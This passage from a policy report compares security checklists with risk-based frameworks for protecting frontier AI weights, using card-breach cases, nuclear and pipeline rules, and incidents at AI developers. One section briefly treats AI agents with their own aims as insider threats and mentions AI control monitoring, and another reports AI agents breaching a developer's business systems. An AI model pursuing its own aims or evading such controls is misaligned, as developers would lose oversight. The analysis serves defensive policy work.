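| IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) | Organisations without the controls | 92% | 8 |

The five controls stayed broadly the same, but the relative claim rate fell by four-fifths in two years. The scheme may have improved, but a change that large suggests the figure depends heavily on the year and on who is in the comparison group. None of these publications explains how the insurer chose that group.

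The data come from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification, as the NCSC's head of industry assurance explains in a blog post (Anne W, *A decade of Cyber Essentials*). The insurance provides £25,000 of cover and is available only to UK-based organisations that have a turnover below £20 million and certify their whole business. The figures therefore mainly describe small organisations, and a frontier developer would be far too large to qualify.

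The 80% figure compares holders of the same policy, so differences in cover do not distort the result. But the published accounts mention no adjustment for an organisation's size, industry or quality of management.

Self-selection could produce a large difference in claim rates even if certification had no effect. Suppose that careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless firms a 10% chance, with or without a certificate. If nine in ten certified firms are careful but only one in ten uncertified firms is, the claim rates would be 1.9% and 9.1%. Certified firms would then make 79% fewer claims, almost exactly the figure for 2023.

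How firms get the policy may add to the effect. A certified firm gets the insurance free if it opts in, and may forget it is covered. An uncertified firm with the same policy has presumably paid for it, perhaps because it expects to need it, and is more likely to remember to claim.

The government's evaluation gives some support to the self-selection explanation. Certified organisations rated how fully they would have put each control in place without the scheme, and the averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. DSIT warns that the organisations may have overrated themselves. In a follow-up interview, one large company said the scheme had alerted it to 500 or 600 machines near the end of their supported life, which nobody would otherwise have been watching. More than a third of users said they first got certified mainly for government contracts, so not all joined because they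 were unusually careful.

Self-selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole 92%, and the simulated test of the five controls is independent evidence that they stop many ordinary attacks. Cyber Essentials most likely reduces claims among small firms, though probably by much less than 92%. These data don't show whether it works against capable attackers, whom the scheme was not designed to stop.

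DSIT's evaluation does not narrow the range much. It surveyed 606 current and former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate, but did not match the two groups or measure how often attacks succeeded. Many users received the survey through the companies that certify them, and only 6% of the uncertified organisations telephoned took part. The researchers considered surveying organisations before and after certification, which would have been more informative but would have taken at least a year longer.

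Most of the results are therefore opinions. For example, 82% of users were confident that the controls had improved their protection. The evaluation also cites an earlier survey, in which 50% of certified organisations had noticed someone targeting them in the past year, compared with 24% of uncertified ones. As in the Israeli survey, better detection may explain some of this gap.

The one report on a mandate comes from St James's Place, a British wealth manager that requires Cyber Essentials Plus throughout its network of partner firms. It told IASME, which runs the scheme for the government, that security incidents had fallen by around 80%. A mandate reduces self-selection because careless firms have to take part too. But the figure is the company's own count, with no comparison group, and the company also credits "best practise" that came with the scheme. The result may not apply to the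 basic certificate, which has no independent test.

### Adding to the required controls

Most firms seem to do more than their standards require, which none of these comparisons takes into account. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey of 40 American security professionals, 37 of whom said that their organisations had added measures to those that their standards required. Only ten thought that compliance protected them adequately from most threats. Twelve said that it failed against sophisticated attacks, and seven that it failed against insiders.

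The respondents worked in government, education, healthcare, technology and other essential services. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and social media, so people who were unhappy with compliance may have been more likely to answer. Their criticism extends beyond checklists, since 33 of the 40 used the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. Under that framework, login checks should be "commensurate with the risk", and the researchers say they could not tell whether two-factor login went beyond this. When a standard leaves the choice of controls to the organisation, it is hard to tell which controls exceed it.

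Two-factor login was nevertheless the most common addition, with 32 users. Others included software that watches individual computers for suspicious activity (26), regular reviews of who has access to what (21) and threat hunting, in which staff search for intruders who have got past the defences (20). All of these would be useful at a frontier developer.

More than half of the respondents said that a past security incident had led their organisations to add measures beyond the list, more than gave any other reason. One pointed out that a security team with a perfect record risks losing its budget to another department. A company that waits for an incident before adding measures can learn a lot from a minor one, but if the first incident is the theft of its model weights, new measures will come too late to protect them.

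Eleven respondents described added measures that brought little or no benefit because they were poorly managed. One organisation spent a six-figure sum on intrusion-detection equipment and left it in storage. Another set up a channel for outsiders to report flaws, but nobody cleared the backlog of reports. Three lost money on threat hunting, partly because they did not know their own networks well enough for the hunters to recognise anything unusual. Ten said they struggled to act on the information their new tools produced.

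Some failures began with the choice of security measure. Sixteen respondents relied heavily on outside experts or marketing to make that choice, and five complained that executives chose products without consulting technical staff. In one case, a new monitoring product worked on only a fraction of the company's computers.

Added measures can also conflict with required ones. No one had checked whether 46 of the added measures were compatible with the standards the organisation had to meet. End-to-end encryption, for instance, can prevent a company from collecting logs that a standard requires. A frontier developer could face a similar conflict if a law required detailed logs of all activity near the weights while the developer was trying to reduce the amount of data leaving that area.

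Stevens and colleagues found that respondents were most satisfied with measures that need little human attention, such as two-factor login. Their satisfaction does not show how much these measures improve security, and the measures that need the most attention, such as threat hunting, may matter most against a patient intruder.

The researchers suggest that standards should include guidance on managing and auditing added measures, and that audited organisations should tell the standard's writers what they have added and how well it works. The writers could then turn the best additions into requirements. This would be easier for frontier AI than for most industries, because a regulator could ask every developer directly. The regulator would have to keep the answers secret, since they would show an attacker which developers lacked a given measure.

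### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have randomly assigned organisations to either a checklist or a risk-based framework and compared the results. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, the review of 18 studies of security controls, notes that no authority collects evidence about which controls work. *Natural and Quasi-Natural Experiments to Evaluate Cybersecurity Policies* describes randomised trials in this field as potentially expensive, possibly unethical and impractical. It recommends looking for situations where a policy happened to reach some organisations and not others, much as Grindal did.

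Randomisation is sometimes possible, however. In 2023 and 2024, a British programme helped 311 small and vulnerable organisations get Cyber Essentials Plus at no cost, according to IASME. If such a programme had more applicants than places, it could select participants by lottery and track incidents among all applicants. If one in ten uncertified organisations would have an incident worth an insurance claim in a year, and each group had 311 organisations, a true reduction of 92% would mean about 31 incidents among those not selected and two or three among those selected. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

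A third group could receive the same money and advice to carry out a risk assessment and choose its own controls. That would finally compare the two approaches directly, at least for small organisations facing common criminals. The design would not work for frontier developers, because there are too few of them to divide into groups and successful spying would not produce an insurance claim that researchers could count.

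## Case reports from compliant firms and AI developers

A case report traces one attack from the initial intrusion to the loss, so it can show which control was missing and why an auditor passed the company anyway. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody investigates the certified companies that attackers failed to steal from. The best-documented cases are thefts of payment-card data by ordinary criminals. The public record on AI developers is thinner, and most of its cases involve the theft of something other than model weights.

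### Target, 53 days after certification

The American retailer Target held a PCI DSS certificate when criminals broke in. Mulligan (2014), Target's chief financial officer, told the Senate in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* that the company had met about 300 requirements. In later written answers, he said the security firm Trustwave had certified Target on 20 September 2013. The intruders entered on 12 November that year.

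The attackers first used an infected email to steal the login that a Pennsylvania refrigeration contractor used for billing and project management on Target's network. By 30 November 2013 they had put malware on most of Target's cash registers, where it copied card data from memory before Target's systems encrypted it. They took about 40 million card records and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. Much of this account comes from *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which Senate Commerce Committee staff based on press reports and expert analyses because Target had not finished its own investigation.

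PCI DSS required two-factor login for remote access to the payment network. The contractor's billing system was not technically part of that network, and a former Target manager said the company rarely asked small contractors for a second factor. So Target could formally meet the requirement while an outsider used one stolen password to get into its systems.

The assessor had certified only the part of the network that handled card data. That makes sense if a strong barrier separates that part from the rest, but Target's barrier seems to have been very weak. Verizon, a telecoms company with a security business, began testing the network days after the breach, and KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained a confidential report on the tests. The testers found "no controls limiting their access to any system", including the registers. They took over a deli scale in one store and used it to communicate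 with registers in another. Within a week, they had cracked 86% of the 547,470 passwords they collected.

Target would neither confirm nor deny that the report was authentic. If it is, both the checklist and the audit probably failed. PCI DSS bans default passwords on the systems it covers, and the testers found them on important internal servers. Either the assessor missed the passwords, or the audit wrongly excluded those servers, from which an intruder could reach the registers.

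Target's upkeep of its controls also failed. It had a comprehensive programme for finding software flaws, but fixed them late or not at all. Its security software sent urgent alerts when the intruders installed the tools for moving data out, but staff did not act on them. The alerts may have looked like more false alarms, because Target's systems logged more than a billion events a day, which software cut to a few hundred for people to review. Mulligan confirmed that staff had evaluated some of the intruders' activity.

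A developer could make the same mistake by letting a supplier's account reach its research systems. The controls written for model weights would help more at the end of the attack, when data leaves the network. The thieves who breached Target sent out about 11 gigabytes in two weeks. At that pace, copying one terabyte of weights would take about three and a half years, so a hardware cap on outbound data could stop the theft of a large model even if staff ignored every alert. The cap would have done little for Target because card records are so small.

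### Heartland and the network outside the audit

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for more than 250,000 merchants. It kept an office network for email and other routine work, and a separate network for card data. A firewall around card data is the first requirement of PCI DSS, and Heartland had passed its assessments for five years in a row.

In late December 2007, an attacker entered database commands into a web form on Heartland's office network, a technique called SQL injection. Heartland noticed within two days and tried to clean up, but some of the malware survived. The intruders then spent almost six months hiding and trying to reach the payment network, according to *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010), a summary of a workshop with Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr. At least three connections joined the office and payment networks, one of which Heartland's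 technology chief had set up.

The intruders were in the payment network by 14 May 2008 and stayed until Visa noticed a pattern of fraud that October. By one count they stole 88 million card numbers, while Thaw gives about 130 million.

Trustwave had renewed Heartland's certificate in April 2008, after the injection and shortly before the theft. Its vulnerability scans left out the office application with the flaw because it was supposed to have no link to card data. Under the industry's scanning rules, the customer is ultimately responsible for defining what the scan covers. Heartland also appears to have told Trustwave that it had found a flaw, but not that someone had exploited it.

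Visa gave two explanations of the Heartland breach that do not fit together well. *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland*, a blogger's report (Dissent, 2009), quotes Visa's risk chief blaming a "lack of ongoing vigilance in maintaining compliance". But *Trustwave sued for $40m over Heartland PCI-DSS checks* (iTnews), which describes a suit by Heartland's insurers, says Visa also found that Trustwave had been wrong to certify the company. The failures it listed included default passwords and a lack of network monitoring. If Heartland had never met the standard, the breach could not have resulted from a failure to maintain compliance.

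The dates favour the second explanation. *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009) quotes Heartland insisting that nothing significant had changed between the April certification and the May intrusion. The flaw was certainly older than the certificate. Carr said it had existed for several years and remained through repeated audits, although other evidence dates it only to July 2007. An expert for the insurers later argued that Trustwave's 2008 report mentioned remote access to the payment network, so the audit should have covered the office network.

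Audit scope was therefore the main failure at Heartland, and the company's incomplete disclosure made it worse. PCI DSS also had a gap. It required companies to encrypt card numbers when storing them or sending them over public networks, but not when moving them inside their own networks, where the intruders collected them. Carr responded by backing encryption along the whole route. Model weights are similarly exposed while a model is running, so the SL5 draft requires chips that decrypt them internally.

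### Was any breached firm compliant?

The card industry's usual reply is that no compliant company has ever been breached. At a congressional hearing in March 2009, two witnesses submitted statements titled *Do the Payment Card Industry Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* Majka (2009), Visa's head of fraud control, knew of no breached company that had fully implemented and maintained the standard. Russo (2009), who ran the industry's standards council, said the card companies' investigations had found none either. He added that an assessment shows compliance only at the time it is done, since a company could delay a patch the next day and no longer comply.

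Later figures seem to support them. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) reports that none of the victims in nearly 300 card breaches the company investigated from 2010 to 2016 were fully compliant at the time. Lapses are also common. Verizon's *Data Breaches Linked to Lack of PCI Standards Compliance* (2015) reports that only 28% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after their assessment. *Compliance Cautions* notes that many organisations do the required work just before an audit and then neglect it until the next one.

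The snapshot argument is stronger for old certificates than for the famous cases. If companies lapse at a steady rate and 28% remain compliant after a year, only about one in six would have lapsed after 53 days, the gap between certification and breach at Target. Heartland's gap was shorter, and the grocery chain Hannaford had none. Clarke (2009), the hearing's chair, reported in the opening statement, *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?*, that Hannaford learned of stolen card numbers on 27 February 2008 and received its certificate the next day. Criminals had malware on servers at all its stores while the assessor was approving them.

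Verizon found no fully compliant companies among nearly 300 victims. How strongly this suggests that compliance protects companies depends on how strictly the investigators judged it. If 20% of companies are fully compliant at any moment, 300 victims would almost certainly include some compliant ones unless compliance helped a great deal. But suppose a strict investigator checks 300 requirements and a typical company meets each one 98% of the time, independently of the others. Only about 0.2% of companies would pass, so there would be a roughly even chance of finding no compliant companies among 300 victims even if compliance did nothing.

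After a breach, investigators have reason to be stricter than assessors because they know where the attacker went. The standard is also broad enough that a successful attack is often evidence of a violation. For example, Visa counted Heartland's vulnerability to SQL injection as a violation of PCI DSS. If every exploitable flaw counts as non-compliance, the claim that no compliant company has been hacked is nearly true by definition. A fair test would have the same investigators use the same methods to examine similar companies that had not been breached.

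Money is also at stake, because a breached company's liability to the card networks depends partly on whether it complied. Star Tribune's *Target expects challenge from card companies over data breach* quotes Target's prediction that the networks' own investigator would claim it had not complied. CBS News reported that Target expected to dispute such claims and then settle. Heartland settled with Visa for $60 million. Verizon sells both compliance assessments and breach investigations.

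Even if the industry is right, its reply is of limited use to a regulator. A regulator sees the certificate, and these cases show that a company can hold one without meeting the standard. The reply does suggest that PCI DSS contains useful controls. Better enforcement of its existing rules would probably have made the thefts at Target and Heartland harder. A legislator who wanted a list for frontier developers would therefore have to put at least as much effort into deciding who sets the audit's scope and checking compliance between audits as into writing the list.

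### The pipeline rule that lasted a year

US pipeline operators have worked under both a detailed list of security measures and its replacement. In May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, and the company shut down a pipeline that supplies much of the East Coast's fuel. Its chief executive told the Senate that the attackers had got in through an old remote-access account without two-factor login. That July, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered the roughly 100 most important operators to adopt specific measures, including the fixed patching deadlines of 15 and 30 days.

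Operators objected that the rules suited office computers better than the equipment that controls pumps and valves. Such equipment runs continuously, and a badly tested patch can stop it. According to Columbia University SIPA, the critics called for "performance-based" regulation but actually wanted general principles or management duties.

The TSA replaced the directive in July 2022. The new version sets broad outcomes, such as keeping an intruder in the office network from reaching the control systems, and requires patching according to risk. Each operator writes a plan for achieving the outcomes and submits it to the TSA. Once the TSA approves the plan, the operator must follow it, and inspectors can check whether it does.

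That approval step is the main difference from the state laws on frontier AI. A developer in California also writes its own plan and must follow it, but no official has to approve it. Requiring approval could catch a developer whose plan assumed a weak attacker or left out its research cluster. But the regulator would need enough experts to judge the plans, which is more realistic for a few AI developers than for 100 pipeline companies.

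There appears to be no public evidence on whether the new version works better. The TSA has renewed it several times and proposed in 2024 to make a similar approach permanent, so the agency evidently prefers it, but that doesn't show that it improves security. Serious incidents are also too few for a simple comparison. If 100 operators each had a 5% yearly chance of a serious incident, there would be about five in a typical year. A rule that halved the risk would cut that to two or three, which is well within normal yearly variation. The episode is better evidence about politics, because the companies objected to a list written quickly after a crisis, and it lasted only a year.

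### What has left AI developers

The publicly known incidents at AI developers involve very different kinds of loss.

| Company and date | What got out | How |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Confidential files on AI chips and the software that runs them | An engineer uploaded them to a personal account |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Details of AI technology from staff discussions | A hacker entered an internal messaging system |
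| Meta, March 2023 | Complete weights of the LLaMA models | Someone shared a copy meant for approved researchers |
| Several US developers, advisory of September 2026 | Large numbers of model outputs | Chinese companies allegedly used them to train rival models |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Some customer contact and account details | Outside researchers got in through third-party software |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Not publicly known | An engineer allegedly hid a recording device in a meeting room |

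Only the LLaMA case involved weights. Meta announced the models in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers whose applications it accepted, so nobody needed to break into Meta to get them. About a week later, a download link appeared on the message board 4chan. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fitted on an ordinary hard drive. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall them.

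Meta restricted access and made recipients sign an agreement, as a corporate control list would have required. RAND's SL2 benchmark keeps weights on the company's servers, so a developer that followed it would not have sent the files out. The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of an early customer posted a version of an older model. A mandatory list should therefore cover everyone who lawfully holds a copy, as well as the developer's own network.

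### Insiders and ideas

The Google case is the clearest example of insider theft. According to the indictment, the software engineer Linwei Ding began uploading confidential files in May 2022, and the original charges covered more than 500. Ding avoided immediate detection by copying material into a note-taking program on a company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and sending those to a personal account. At the time, Ding was also working with two technology companies in China. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make Ding appear to be at work. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

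Ordinary corporate standards address this route. Annex A of ISO 27001, for example, includes staff screening, access restrictions and measures to prevent data leakage. But Ding had a legitimate reason to see some of the material, and he evaded the monitoring for about a year by changing the material's format. A bandwidth cap would not have stopped him from taking a few hundred documents either. The most relevant measures are the insider-threat programme in RAND's SL3 benchmark and the compartmentalisation of research ideas that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe.

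*The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that an intruder had taken details from an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. The intruder did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The public account doesn't explain how the intruder got in, so we can't tell which control failed. Standard control lists cover logins and monitoring for messaging systems. RAND's benchmarks for securing weights focus on the model file, so a developer could follow them closely and still have staff describing important methods in a chat channel.

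The alleged recording device raises the same problem in a physical form. *OpenAI employee arrested*, an October 2026 report by the technology site TechSpot, describes the engineer's arrest on 9 October. OpenAI said it had seen no sign of access to model weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. Corporate standards require locks and visitor controls, which would not keep out an employee. RAND's SL4 benchmark bans other devices near the equipment that holds the weights, but this ban would not cover an executive meeting room. A checklist meant to protect spoken secrets would have to extend device bans and searches to rooms where people discuss research.

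### Business systems and paying customers

*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet) reports that in October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral said it reached salary records and internal messages through third-party software. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the intrusion had not exposed weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which Cathedral denied.

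Corporate lists cover this route best, since they include supplier checks, patching and limits on what connected software can reach. The route also resembles the start of the Target attack, which began in a billing system. If Anthropic's account is right, its intruders, unlike Target's, did not get from the business systems to the most valuable assets. The public evidence does not show whether they could have done so with more time, and Heartland was wrong to believe that its own two networks were separate.

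Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, requires no intrusion. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

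Encryption, enclaves and guards do not protect against distillation through a public service, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. Useful controls include identity checks on customers, usage limits and automated monitoring for suspicious patterns of questions, which standard corporate checklists do not require in this form. The SL5 draft would prevent this kind of distillation only because its isolated network cannot offer a public service. A developer that wants to sell access to its best model has to accept some risk of distillation.

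How much distillation helps Chinese developers is uncertain. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report of November 2026, an unnamed US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. But if distillation gives a rival much of a model's ability for the price of a subscription, that rival has less reason to attempt a costly theft, so the absence of known thefts is weaker evidence that security works.

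### No confirmed theft of weights

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment backed by some 30 countries, recorded no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA leak is not an exception if theft means breaking into a developer, because Meta had handed out the files itself. Based on the accounts OpenAI and Anthropic have given, the incidents of October 2026 did not add a confirmed theft either.

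Concluding that developers' present controls are good enough would be a mistake, because card theft produces a signal that weight theft lacks. Target learned of its breach from the Justice Department, Heartland from Visa, and Hannaford from a notice that its customers' cards were on sale. In each case the thieves had to use or sell the stolen data, and banks saw the fraud. An intelligence service that copied a model could run it on its own computers for years without anyone outside noticing.

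Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 intrusion in April of that year but did not tell the public or the FBI. Its executives reasoned that no customer information was involved and that the hacker was probably a private individual with no links to a foreign government. The public learned of it from journalists more than a year later. The Google case became known through a prosecution, and Cathedral had a commercial interest in publicising its own success, which a state carrying out a quiet theft would not have.

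Suppose that each of five developers had a 20% chance of having its weights stolen each year, that developers noticed one theft in ten, and that half of the noticed thefts became public. Over five years there would be about five thefts, but the chance that none became public would be about 78%. Under these assumptions, an observer should expect a clean public record even though theft is common.

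## Where the comparison with enterprise IT holds and fails

No theft of model weights has been confirmed, so anyone writing rules for frontier developers has to rely on findings from ordinary companies. Those findings rest on assumptions about attackers, losses and technology that mostly don't hold at a frontier developer. Some of these differences favor a fixed list of controls, while others favor letting companies assess their own risks.

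### What every attacker uses

The comparison holds best for the first steps of an attack. Weak passwords, careless suppliers and unpatched servers are easy to exploit, so an intelligence service has as much reason to use them as a criminal gang does. It may even prefer them to secret software flaws, because each use of such a flaw risks revealing it to the vendor. RAND's experts gave tricking staff the highest feasibility score for each of the three strongest grades of attacker. The thieves who robbed Target and the researchers who entered Anthropic's business systems both got in through a supplier.

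Hardening, fast patching and full coverage of two-factor login should therefore reduce risk for frontier developers too, but probably not by the same amount as in the enterprise findings. A criminal who finds one route blocked can move on to another company, but a spy who wants a particular model will try another route into the same company. Suppose there are three routes, each with an independent 30% chance of success. A spy who tries all three has a 66% chance of getting in. Completely blocking one route lowers that chance only to 51%, but it stops a criminal who would have tried only that route.

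### Six assumptions

Most of the enterprise data describe attackers who will accept any victim, but frontier developers also face attackers who have chosen them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 specialists, who consistently reported that states were targeting US AI capabilities. Determined attackers are a problem for both checklists and risk-based frameworks. They can read a published checklist and look for what it omits, while a company assessing its own risks doesn't know what foreign intelligence services can do. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share classified intelligence about threats with developers. This difference from enterprise IT favours neither approach, but it is a reason for a government to decide which attackers the defences must stop.

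In enterprise IT, many firms can pool data on their losses, and insurers have thousands of claims to learn from. The experts who drafted the EU's code expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 providers, and none has reported a theft of model weights. The lack of data is a bigger problem for a risk-based framework than for a checklist, because nobody can check a company's estimate of the chance of theft against past cases. Checklist writers also have to guess, but they can consult several developers and the intelligence agencies first. The lack of data therefore modestly favours a checklist over unsupervised self-assessment. It is a weaker argument against assessments that a regulator reviews, since a regulator could examine 15 companies one at a time.

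**The firm bears most of the loss.** If the public would bear most of it, as in the earlier example of the $80 million control, a company can assess its risk honestly and still reject a control whose benefit to society well exceeds its cost. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in security measures that companies cannot justify commercially. Columbia University SIPA suggests minimum security baselines where a company's failure would harm outsiders. The public's exposure to loss is the strongest argument for a mandatory list, but it supports only controls that reduce the public's losses by more than they cost.

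In enterprise IT, a company that can recover from an incident can also learn from it, and risk-based frameworks encourage this. A frontier AI developer cannot recall stolen weights, so its controls have to be in place before the first theft. This favours a list of preventive controls, especially ones that work even if nobody notices the attack. Slowing a theft also helps, because the harm may fade as newer models overtake the stolen one.

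The assumption that technology is stable fails, which favours a risk-based framework. A company can redo its assessment faster than a legislature can amend a list, and Columbia University SIPA argues that management duties may suit cybersecurity better than measurable targets because the technology keeps changing. The advantage is smaller for physical controls and bandwidth limits, which should go out of date more slowly than rules about software.

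Enterprise IT's controls on insiders are designed for people, but frontier developers increasingly give AI agents access to their code and computers too. Banerjee and Aarne count AI agents with aims of their own among the four main threats to the integrity of AI models, along with nation-states, human insiders and terrorists. Background checks, interviews and compulsory holidays don't protect against such an agent. A rule that two people must approve an action could also fail if both rely on the same compromised model for advice.

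Some controls, including narrow access rights, tamper-proof logs and limits on outbound data, work against both kinds of insider. Others are specific to AI. Under an approach called AI control, a developer accepts that it may never be certain that a model is trustworthy, and focuses on detecting and blocking harmful actions while the model runs. Gekker and colleagues rank permission systems for AI agents among the top ten priorities, but they say organisations have no common basis for deciding what "secure" means for an agent. A detailed list would write immature methods into law, and a company's risk assessment would have little evidence to draw on, so the failure of the comparison here is not yet a reason to prefer either design.

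### How long it takes to copy the weights

The clearest difference between weights and most corporate data is size. If hardware limits all traffic leaving the secure area to 1 million bits a second, a 2-terabyte weight file (16 trillion bits) would take about 185 days to send. A 100-megabyte file, which could hold hundreds of thousands of customer records, would take about 13 minutes.

An AI developer may be able to protect its model weights by limiting how fast data can leave its network, as the SL5 draft proposes, because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights. A retailer could not protect its customer records this way, since a limit slow enough to prevent the theft would also stop the business. Corporate standards are therefore a poor guide to whether such a limit is worth having for an AI developer.

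A developer that uses its model heavily needs a higher limit. Models write in tokens, which are fragments of words that take up roughly four bytes each. If 10,000 AI agents each send out 50 tokens a second, together they need 16 megabits a second. At that speed, an attacker could copy out the weights in under 12 days.

| What leaves | At 1 megabit a second | At 16 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
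|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 2 terabytes | 185 days | 12 days | 4.4 hours |
| Compressed weights, 500 gigabytes | 46 days | 2.9 days | 1.1 hours |
| A million answers of 1,000 tokens each, 4 gigabytes | 8.9 hours | 33 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Customer records, 100 megabytes | 13 minutes | 50 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

The second row accounts for compression. Engineers often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to make a model cheaper to run, usually with some loss of quality. A thief who did the same would have a quarter as much data to send. Under the SL5 draft, only tested and signed code can run near the weights, so the thief would first have to get the compression program past that rule.

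The draft puts each weight enclave in a single building, but a developer may keep copies of the weights in several enclaves. If each of five enclaves limits outbound data to 1 megabit a second, a thief with access to all five could take a different fifth of the file from each and finish in 37 days. The limit should therefore apply to the combined rate for all copies.

Carrying data out on a physical drive avoids the limit. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and someone who carries a full one out of the building in ten minutes moves data at about 27 gigabits a second. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also requires encrypted physical media for transfers too large for the limit. The security of those transfers then depends on who holds the drives and the encryption keys, so human insiders are again a problem.

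The limit also does little to stop a rival from distilling the model, since transferring the million answers in the table would take about nine hours even at the slowest speed.

The limit could still make a good legal requirement because a regulator can measure it, for example by having an auditor send a test file and time it. A law could set a minimum time for copying the weights and let each developer work out the speed limit. Cybersecurity usually lacks outcome-based rules of this kind. But a long minimum time would leave little bandwidth for agents. If a compressed 500-gigabyte copy had to take at least 180 days, all traffic out of the enclaves would have to stay below about 0.26 megabits a second, which is enough for about 160 of the 10,000 agents in the example. Compressing the agents' text would help, but a developer with many agents would probably have to accept a shorter copying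 time or move more of the agents' work inside the enclaves.

### The attacker in nuclear regulation

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI more than retail or banking does in that it has few operators, an accident could harm many outsiders, and a capable enemy might attack a particular site. The main US rule on nuclear plants' computer security, 10 CFR 73.54, dates from 2009. It specifies the kind of attacker plants must defend against and requires them to manage risk, and its guidance lists controls.

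The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the attacker that every nuclear plant must show it can defend against, known as the design basis threat. The NRC added cyber attack to this threat in 2007. *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each operator to provide "high assurance" that it adequately protects the systems that affect safety, security and emergency preparedness against attacks up to and including the design basis threat.

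The operator must identify which digital devices need protection, apply controls to them and set up several layers of defence. It must also train staff, manage cyber risks, check proposed changes before making them, and plan how to detect and recover from attacks. It puts all this in a plan that accounts for site conditions. The NRC reviews and approves the plan, then sends inspectors.

The detailed controls are in two guidance documents rather than in the rule itself. One is from the NRC and the other is from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, and each lists 147 controls. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026), 54 of the 55 operating plants used the industry's template for their plans. The rule lets every plant design its own programme, but in practice it has produced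 something close to a shared checklist. Frontier developers might also adopt a common template if a regulator had to approve their plans, since copying one that has already been approved is the safest way to get approval.

The NRC tests physical security with "force-on-force" exercises, in which mock attackers try to get past a plant's guards. Its cyber inspections have relied much more on documents, interviews and samples of equipment. *Audit of NRC's Cyber Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, described them as "largely programmatic and compliance based" and recommended measures such as testing. The NRC responded in 2021 with a new inspection procedure that lets plants use performance tests to show that their programmes work. Specifying an attacker therefore did not ensure that anyone would simulate its attacks on the plants'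 computers.

### What the nuclear record shows

Implementing the rule and inspecting the results took 12 years. Operators had to submit plans by November 2009, the NRC expected complete programmes by the end of 2017, and inspectors finished checking them in 2021. A frontier developer could replace its best model many times in that period.

The early plans also covered too much. In 2014, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to limit the rule to devices that could directly damage a reactor's core, sabotage its spent fuel or force an emergency shutdown. It complained that plants had to protect hundreds or thousands of devices, including some that posed no danger, such as fax machines, pagers and certain calculators. The NRC refused in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems* (NRC, 2021), partly because an attacker could use a minor device to reach an important one. But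 it admitted that it had underestimated the rule's costs and that many plants had been overcautious in choosing what to protect. It worked with the industry on guidance that grades devices by the consequences of an attack. A newer rule, *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, takes a similar approach for plants licensed under a different part of the Code of Federal Regulations.

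Self-assessment can lead to too much protection as well as too little, depending on who checks it. Nuclear operators knew that inspectors could cite them for leaving out a device, so they had a reason to be overcautious and include anything doubtful. Frontier developers have the opposite incentive when they decide which models need strong protection, because in most cases no official can overrule them.

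A list of 147 controls also left it unclear what operators had to do. From January 2022 to September 2025, inspectors identified 339 deficiencies involving 73 of the controls, or about three per inspection. Some operators told the auditors that many findings came from unclear guidance and from inspectors who interpreted the same control differently. During one inspection, the auditors saw operators and inspectors repeatedly disagree about how to evaluate particular controls. The guidance does not specify how extensively a plant must implement each control, and the NRC had issued no further explanation. The ease of checking that supporters of lists cite depends on how precisely each item is written.

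The 339 deficiencies are poor evidence about how secure the plants are. Some may be serious weaknesses and others faults in paperwork. The number of findings has fallen since 2022, which could reflect better security or operators learning what inspectors look for. The auditors judged the inspection programme fundamentally robust, but they assessed its staff, guidance and procedures, not how often an attack would succeed.

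Political support for strict rules can weaken too. After a May 2025 executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens, the NRC planned to inspect each plant's cybersecurity every three years instead of every two, which would cut inspections from 27 to 19 a year. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) reports that NRC staff also proposed cutting the hours of direct security inspections, including those for the force-on-force programme, by about half.

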